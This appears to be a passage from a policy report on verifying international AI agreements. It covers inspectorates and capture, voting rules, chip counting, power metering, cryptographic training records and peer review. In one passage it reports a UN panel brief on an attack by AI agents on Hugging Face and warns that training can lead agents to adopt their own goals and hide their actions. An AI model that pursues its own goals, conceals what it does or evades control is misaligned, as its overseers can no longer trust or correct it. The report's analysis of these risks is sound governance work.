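American agencies used this arrangement to spy on Iraq for their own purposes. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, reportedly without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997. The accusation was partly true, but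 it was also useful to Iraq, which had repeatedly lied to the inspectors about its weapons.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose staff had to be UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq still kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of invasion.

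An AI inspectorate looking for undeclared data centres would need similar help, and much of it would come from the United States or China. Any camera or meter it left in a data centre could hide a second device, as happened in Iraq.

### Hosts that pick their inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, so a host can turn away anyone it suspects of spying. In September 2023 Iran used this right against a group of inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran.

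Iran barred International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors whom diplomats identified as French and German. It presented the decision as a response to pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany at the agency's board, so it seems to have cared more about the inspectors' nationality than about their conduct. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented but accepted that the agreement formally permitted it. The director general can refer repeated refusals to the board if they impede inspections, but the board cannot make a state admit an inspector.

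The Chemical Weapons Convention gives hosts less power to reject inspectors. A state has 30 days to object to a name on the list of inspectors, and once it learns of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. In a challenge inspection, the team may not include nationals of the accusing state or the state being inspected.

For AI, that last rule would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Suppose 60 people are qualified, of whom 25 are American, 15 are Chinese and 20 are from other countries. If the United States requests an inspection in China, only those 20 can go. If China has already rejected the 12 of them who come from American allies, eight remain, which is too few for a team of ten.

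### Agencies that Washington considers captured

Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he complained that the WHO had mishandled the COVID-19 pandemic and had not shown that it was independent of its members' political influence, and that China paid far less than the United States. In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2026, saying the agency promoted divisive causes and a "globalist" agenda.

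In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some wasteful or redundant and others "captured" by people whose agendas ran against American interests. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), even though the United States and other governments approve its summaries line by line. That right of approval was not enough to keep this administration in the panel.

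Critics reply that leaving makes capture more likely. In May 2025, while the United States was withdrawing from the WHO, China promised the organization $500 million over five years. The administration seems to accept this argument in some technical fields. Officials told the Associated Press that they wanted more American influence in standard-setting bodies where China competes, such as the International Telecommunication Union. The United States may be more likely to stay in a narrow technical body than in one with a broad social mandate, though a later president could still withdraw.

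### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The administration brought the same suspicions to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which cannot inspect or regulate anyone. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, along with a conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It publishes one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. Governments, companies and researchers meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year to discuss the report and share experience.

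The negotiators disagreed about how much control governments should have over the panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under a May 2025 draft, a 20-member committee, half of it nominated by states, would have appointed the panel, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the final text, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

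Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General chose 19 women and 21 men. Two are American and two are Chinese.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence,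 and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

The panel has no authority over AI, so the worry about ceding authority applies to what the panel might become. The complaint about how members were selected is stronger. The resolution set criteria but let the Secretary-General choose among 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly then voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Since it could not vote against him alone, it abstained on the whole list.

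The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, at its first meeting on 3 March. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

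The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, though the European Union's diplomatic service counted more than 170 in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The co-chairs of the Dialogue saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

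- AI's promise and its wider effects
- unequal access to computing power and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

None of the four mentions inspection or a regulator.

The panel's first brief, released on 21 September, concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), lists three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control,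 but it warned that stopping one incident did not ensure that more capable systems could be stopped.

The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and governments have no right to edit them. This lets the panel publish much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years, according to Oweke. Some of the panel's designers would have given up part of this independence to gain political support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend and approve the report by a two-thirds majority. Judging by the February vote, the United States would lose most such votes if the council resembled the Assembly.

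Other critics worry more about companies and donors than about authoritarian governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel's report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what terms. They also say the report plays down disagreement among the members and relies heavily on evidence from AI developers, even though it criticises those developers' self-assessment. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. When a reporter asked her in September about warnings of human extinction, she said investing in fear was "not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. She may well be right,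 but her employer builds the kind of model the panel assesses.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) goes further and alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation shows why the panel would benefit from publishing each member's interests and barring members from work that affects those interests, as Tucker and colleagues recommend. Even if the ties exist, they would not show that anyone had altered a finding.

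The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments on shared priorities. Later in 2027 the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). That gives Washington some reason to suspect he wants more than reports, but he can't widen the panel's mandate himself.

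### How abstentions can decide an inspection

A body with inspectors needs a rule for deciding when one state's suspicion justifies inspecting another. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have nearly opposite rules.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the council | 41 | 51 |
| What the vote can do | Stop the inspection | Approve the inspection |
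| Votes required | 31 against (three quarters) | 30 in favour |
| Time limit for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Whom an abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |

Suppose about 30 per cent of each council backs the accuser, 30 per cent backs the accused, and the rest abstain to stay out of the quarrel. On the chemical weapons council, about 12 members vote to stop the inspection, far short of the 31 needed, so it goes ahead. On the test-ban council, about 15 members vote for the inspection, half the 30 required, so it is blocked. Under the test-ban rule, 22 members can stop any inspection by withholding support.

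A leading AI state would therefore want the chemical weapons rule when it accuses a rival and the test-ban rule when a rival accuses it. It has to choose before it knows which will happen more often. Let B be what it gains by inspecting its rival and C what it loses when the rival inspects it, and suppose it expects to make one request and face one. If 95 per cent of requests go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, that rule is worth

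0.95B − 0.95C.

Under the test-ban rule, the result depends on the state's friends. Say a well-connected state wins approval for 60 per cent of its own requests, while only 20 per cent of those against it succeed. The rule is then worth

0.6B − 0.2C,

which is better than the chemical weapons rule whenever C is more than about 0.47B. For its less popular rival the percentages are reversed, and the test-ban rule is better only if C is more than about 2.1B. The rival would have to care about secrecy more than twice as much as about catching a cheat.

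The voting threshold for inspections seems to have mattered a lot to China in the 1996 negotiations over the nuclear test-ban treaty. A late draft required only a simple majority of 26 to approve an inspection, and China held out until the United States agreed to raise the number to 30. China might ask for a similar threshold in an AI treaty. The United States might not object, because although it has more allies, it also has more frontier laboratories to protect.

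The test-ban treaty gives its council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, while the chemical weapons convention gives its council 12. There is little experience to draw on, because the chemical weapons procedure has gone largely unused and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. An AI treaty would do better with the shorter limit, since an operator can delete a log in minutes. But 12 hours leaves little time to recognise a request that a rival has made out of spite, and the chemical weapons council may stop only requests that are frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

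### Vetoes and weighted votes

A veto would reassure the United States and China more than any majority rule would. It would also let each of them block inspections of itself and its friends, as the permanent members of the Security Council can block resolutions. The chemical weapons rule, by contrast, bars both the accuser and the accused from voting. A narrower veto could cover new limits and new powers but not individual inspections, so that no leading state would be bound by rules it had opposed.

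Votes could also depend on what each state has at stake. In the International Monetary Fund, they depend largely on financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it alone can block the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent.

Computing power would be an obvious basis for allocating votes in an AI body, but it is too concentrated. According to The National's summary of the panel's preliminary report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. With votes in those proportions, the United States alone could pass anything that needed a simple majority. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the United States and China would each have a veto, and together they could pass anything without the other states. The other states would have no reason to join except to receive information.

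A double majority gives both groups some power. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could require a majority of all members and a majority of those with frontier laboratories. But if only two members had such laboratories, each would again have a veto.

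Reserving seats for leading states is a milder concession. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reserves them for states with the largest chemical industries. A reserved seat guarantees that a leading state will be heard and will learn of problems early, but not that it will get the result it wants.

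### What the remedies cost

Both leading states would want to vet inspectors before letting them see anything secret. A joint office could check candidates for past intelligence work, foreign payments and recent jobs at frontier laboratories. Each host could then reject up to 10 per cent of the list without giving reasons. Rejecting a third, as Iran did, would breach the agreement. A government that had used up its rejections might still have to admit somebody it distrusted.

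Teams that include inspectors from rival countries are better at preventing biased findings than at protecting secrets. If an American and a Chinese inspector must both sign a report, each will watch for bias in the other, but one of them will be inside a rival country's facility. Inspectors from third countries could instead go in alone and later show the American and Chinese inspectors a limited record. But they would probably know less about frontier AI, and the record would omit anything they failed to notice.

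A ban on seconded staff would end the arrangement that failed in Iraq, but the body would then have to compete for recruits with laboratories that pay far more than the UN. Its permanent staff would also fall behind the technology within a few years. The chemical weapons inspectorate generally limits service to seven years, which brings in people with newer knowledge but sends experienced staff home, perhaps to a government job. Barring former staff from working for an intelligence agency or a laboratory for two years would reduce that risk but make recruitment even harder.

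Funding is another way to control a body. The UN panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that nobody can match a donor to a finding. An inspectorate could go further and be funded by an endowment. If it spent $100 million a year and could safely draw 4 per cent of its capital, it would need $2.5 billion at the start. Members could then no longer withhold money, which is a peaceful way to discipline a body that exceeds its mandate. Congress has often used that power and would be reluctant to give it up.

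A small membership would reduce the risk of leaks. Suppose each member's nominee has a 2 per cent chance of passing secrets to a government, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five members and about 45 per cent with thirty. But American officials would assume a higher chance for China's nominee. If they thought it was 50 per cent, a body of five that included China would have a 54 per cent chance of a leak. They would be comfortable only in a small body that excluded China, and therefore China's laboratories.

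## Checking compliance without handing over secrets

A state that accepts inspectors will still want them to learn as little as possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that lets a state confirm another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. No existing method fully achieves this. Some methods measure things outside the chips, such as electricity use. Others let a computer examine the secret material and release only the result of the check.

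### What inspectors need to know about a training run

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a laboratory declares a run on 100,000 chips that can each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the laboratory reports 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that they did 40 per cent of what they could have done at full speed. The run lasted 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is

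100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is within the limit. To check this, an inspector needs to know:

- how many chips took part and how fast they can run
- how long the run lasted
- how hard the chips worked
- whether chips elsewhere contributed
- whether the run began with a model that had already used up part of the limit

She doesn't need the weights, because two very different models can take the same amount of computing to train. She doesn't need to read the training data or code either, although some of the methods below require a computer to process them.

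How much of this she needs depends on the limit. At full speed, the site could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the limit were 10²⁷, the chip count and the dates would be enough to show that the site complied, provided the run used no other chips and didn't build on earlier training. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶, she would also need evidence that utilisation stayed below 64 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in four proposed agreements. Two would forbid runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. The lowest limit would forbid even South Korea's A.X K1. The site in the example would reach that limit in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing almost continuously.

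### Observation from outside

Satellites can find a large data centre without its owner's consent, mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though that figure rests on a single analysis. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. Electricity records can help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see them.

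Sales records show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch had located only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities.

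Outside observation therefore provides a rough check on whether a state has declared all its large sites. It reveals little that a rival couldn't already learn, so states have few grounds to object. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outside observation can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. At the speed and utilisation in the example, 10,000 chips would take about four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take 145 days.

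### Counting chips and metering power

Inspectors can check a declared chip count by comparing serial numbers on site with a register, sampling at random as in the managed-access visit described earlier. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site had declared 10,000 chips or a million. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The inspectors would also see some of the site's layout, and many states would object to having foreigners in the building at all.

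Counting chips doesn't show how much computing they did. A meter on the power supply might, since every operation uses energy, and the host would reveal only how much electricity it used and when. But the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work a power record would fail to exclude. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could do in its declared mode. Under the strictest conditions, which include repeating the declared work under observation, it fell to 5.9 per cent of that maximum.

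If those percentages also held for the example, the host could hide up to 9 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations in the worst case, and the meter would be useless for checking the limit. Under the strictest conditions, the host could hide only about 5 × 10²⁵. Added to the declared run, that makes 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, still within the limit. A power meter could therefore confirm compliance, but only if the host also allowed more intrusive checks.

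### Sealed records of training

A laboratory can keep its records secret now and still prove later that it has not altered them. It does this with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a large secret file from the hash. Handing over the hash, which computer scientists call a cryptographic commitment, therefore commits the laboratory to one version of the file.

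A laboratory can commit to thousands of records with a single hash. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this with a Merkle tree, which combines the records' hashes in pairs until only one is left. The laboratory can then open one record and prove that it was in the original set without revealing the others.

In the example, the laboratory could save a copy of the weights every hour, along with a record of the code and data it used in the next hour. Inspectors would receive only the commitment to these 2,160 hourly records. After the run, they would choose some hours at random. For each one, a computer would load the saved weights, check them against the commitment, repeat the hour's training and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the laboratory had misreported a tenth of the hours, repeating 22 randomly chosen hours would have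 about a 90 per cent chance of exposing it. Inspectors could also check the first hour to confirm that the run started from random numbers and not from an existing model.

This shows that the laboratory did the declared work as described, but not what any other chips were doing. Repeating the work also takes a lot of computing. Each hour of the run used 100,000 chip-hours, so repeating 22 hours on 1,000 chips would take about three months. Shorter samples would need less computing. The results may also differ slightly from the original for innocent technical reasons, so both sides would have to agree on how close a match must be.

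Inspectors would learn only whether the records matched, but the computer running the check needs the actual weights, data and code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. It could run each side's secret tests on the other's secret material and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A laboratory would have to send its most valuable files to a data centre that its rival helped build, and the host country might seize the centre in a crisis. Ansari rates proof of training as still needing research.

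### Monitoring the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash whatever goes in or out, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the host to submit the original data to a protected facility, which would check whether it matched the declared work.

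The host might suspect the device of copying more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues therefore split the light in the optical fibre that leads to the inspectors, so the host gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Each side can check the parts it distrusts, and neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 per cent of the records, regardless of the amount of traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Building one that could withstand a hostile intelligence service would probably take much longer.

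Network monitoring makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of a data centre through its cables. It doesn't directly prevent the work itself, and it relies on guards or cameras to close every other way out. The host must also keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. If the data centre serves the public, this data could include the text of customers' conversations. A thief could read them even if the inspectors never do, and customers may still worry even though the foreign government has only the hashes.

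### Tests on the host's machines

When inspectors test a model on the laboratory's machines, the chips can help protect both sides' secrets. Some chips offer confidential computing, which keeps code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The laboratory would load its model into this area, the inspectors would load their test, and only the score would come out. A hash of the weights would show whether the tested model was the one the laboratory had deployed.

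The inspectors need to keep their test secret, but a host that can't read the test can't be sure it won't extract the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a secret test does only what the inspectors claim, but acknowledge that these may never be perfect.

Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of protected testing to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. It would therefore not work for the largest models, which need many chips just to hold them. Nvidia has indicated that it will add multi-chip support.

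A rival would learn something about the model's capabilities even from a perfectly secure test, though reporting only a pass or a fail would limit this. Scher and Thiergart also caution that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a genuine score may still be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Features built into chips

Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. Several such computers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It would reveal only the chip's approximate location, not what the chip was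 doing.

The United States is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

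According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Chip Security Act would let companies satisfy the requirement through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, and it would only locate chips, not disable them. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should come at random or on very short notice, while the March version of the bill mentions "periodic" ones. That version also gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In early December Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

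On 30 November, Nvidia said that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the checks will support audits by the US Commerce Department. A Malaysian operator, for example, may therefore have to prove to the US government where its chips are.

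Chips could also measure their own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors in a data centre could combine their records to prove that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If somebody tried to open the case, it would erase its secret keys. This would answer most of the questions in the example with very little disclosure, but both governments would have to trust the case and the processor inside it.

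### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: features in chips, network devices, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so an agreement that used several wouldn't fail just because one layer did.

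The estimates below cover different stages of work, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Time or cost | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and visiting sites | Possible now | Scher and Thiergart; Ansari |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Some assurance with little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Locating chips by software | Near term; under $1 million over several years | An estimate cited by Ansari |
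| Verification devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work to design, build and install | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Metering built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | An estimate cited by Ansari |
| Full verification of rules on data-centre computing | Not possible in 2025; possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

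Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about devices outside the chips, although they note that nobody yet knows how hard or expensive installing them at scale would be. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Both views can be right if building a device takes months but making it reliable against a hostile state takes years. A government planning an agreement for 2027 would be wise to plan on having only chip counts, interviews and intelligence.

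Methods that rely on people are ready sooner, but they intrude on sovereignty. A whistleblower programme invites a state's own engineers to report to outsiders. Chinese engineers who did so could break the state-secrets law unless Beijing had exempted them, and American engineers with access to classified work would face similar risks.

Waiting for better chips is also risky. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can still require new features by regulating a handful of factories. Ansari warns that this may no longer be true by the time the features are ready.

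### Can technology remove the objection?

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. If the tools work as planned, they would answer much of the objection to revealing model weights and methods. They would do less to persuade a government that doesn't trust the equipment or that objects to the limit being checked.

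Rivals are right to be careful about verification equipment. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The host therefore can't be sure that a verification feature has no hidden purpose, and the inspectors can't be sure that it works. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip the company sold there, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but it would struggle to prove this to a suspicious government.

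Devices outside the chips are easier to trust because they can use older, simpler components, which the parties could inspect or manufacture together. Ansari also argues that protection doesn't have to be absolute, since it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. This is reasonable for a monitoring device but less reassuring for model weights, because finding evidence of a theft doesn't undo it.

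None of these devices can monitor a building that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as training limits get lower. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate mentioned earlier, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take 5 × 10²⁵ in a little over two years. To keep preventing such models, an agreement would have to lower its limit tenfold. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could then reach the limit in 145 days instead of four years.

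The size of a training run is also only a rough guide to what the model can do. Ansari notes that adapting a trained model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally, and that a model can perform better by using more computing when it answers. An inspector could therefore confirm every number in the laboratory's declaration and still miss a dangerous improvement. Testing the model's abilities would help to detect such improvements.

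States may also object to chips that can enforce rules. In one design Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their processors could block a chip that misses a required update, perhaps one due every three months. Whoever controls the licences or updates could shut down another country's data centres, including those that its hospitals and ministries use. International nuclear inspectors have no comparable power over a reactor. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone this power, however well the technology worked.

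Control could be shared. Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states set the rules jointly, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Its members would have to choose between vetoes and majority votes, as the members of an inspectorate would, but with a state's computing power at stake.

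A treaty could avoid this by allowing chips to report their location or work but banning any way to disable them remotely. Other governments would have to believe that the ban was real. A bill that Foster plans for next year would make that harder, because it would require each advanced chip to check that it has a valid licence before it can connect.

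## Using peer review in place of inspection

A state that accepts peer review can avoid most verification devices. Some of these are years away, and some governments would distrust them even if they worked. In a peer review, officials from other states study the state's laws and how its regulators apply them, then publish a judgement. No foreigner tests a model or opens a server rack, and the state decides what, if anything, to change. Although the findings are not binding, this is still delegation in Bradley and Kelley's sense because the reviewers have authority to judge.

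Other states then have to rely on the home regulator. When Hans Blix ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, he compared its inspections to an elevator company's, and said a sign from the building's owner might be less credible. Trager, Harack and colleagues quote him in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), yet they would leave oversight of frontier laboratories to national regulators because that keeps secrets at home.

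### How a mutual evaluation works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. Under the procedures FATF had in force in October 2024, an evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. The standard consists of 40 recommendations, mostly about laws and institutions, and 11 outcomes, which concern whether the system works.
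2. Seven months before the visit, the country reports what it has changed since its last evaluation. About three months later it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies.
3. The assessors study the laws from their desks and mark each requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. Other governments can report how well the country has cooperated with them.
4. The team visits for about 13 to 16 working days. It meets officials and companies, and can see the companies without an official in the room.
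5. The team drafts a report with ratings. Over at least 29 weeks the country comments on two drafts, outside reviewers criticise the text, and the country and the assessors meet to settle disputes.
6. Members debate the report in plenary for three or four hours, concentrating on no more than seven issues. They can order changes only by consensus, so a single friendly government can't soften a rating.
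7. The country has three years to carry out the main recommendations. If its ratings were good, it reports on its own progress. If they were poor, experts from other states check it.
8. The worst performers enter a separate review. Failing grades on 15 of the 40 recommendations, or low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes, are enough. FATF may then name the country publicly.

The procedures FATF (2022) adopted, last amended in June 2026, set a six-year cycle. Countries under increased monitoring go on a public grey list, and the worst cases go on a shorter black list. At one plenary, FATF removed Senegal from the grey list after a successful visit and added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon, according to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*.

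The treatment of secrets is the most useful part for AI. In an advance text of the procedures, FATF (2022) provides for five or six assessors, drawn mainly from other members, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. The country may black out parts of documents, but it has to demonstrate that it complies, so a government that hides too much risks a lower rating. An assessor who receives a blacked-out page can write that the country has not shown compliance, which avoids the dispute that arises when a host turns away an inspector.

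FATF cannot order Algeria to amend a law, but its peer review isn't entirely voluntary, because FATF can review countries that stay outside the system or refuse to let it publish their results.

### A softer model from nuclear safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. Every three years each member writes a report on its own plants and regulator. The other members read it and send written questions, then discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The convention keeps these discussions confidential and lets a state protect information on national-security grounds.

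| | FATF | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Foreign assessors | The state itself, followed by questions from others |
| Visit | Yes | No |
| Ratings | Yes | No |
| What becomes public | The full report | A summary of the meeting, and national reports if states choose |
| Penalty for poor performance | Closer monitoring and possible listing | Criticism from other members |

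Japan had taken part in these reviews for years before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, yet its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan separated the two only in 2012. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on plant design, but the United States and other members opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. States can easily join a system this lenient, but a government can go through several rounds of review without correcting a known weakness.

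### Evidence that reviews change conduct

Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, in which 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The rise is large, but there is no comparison group, and FATF both sets the standard and grades countries against it. The figures also measure compliance, not how much money criminals launder.

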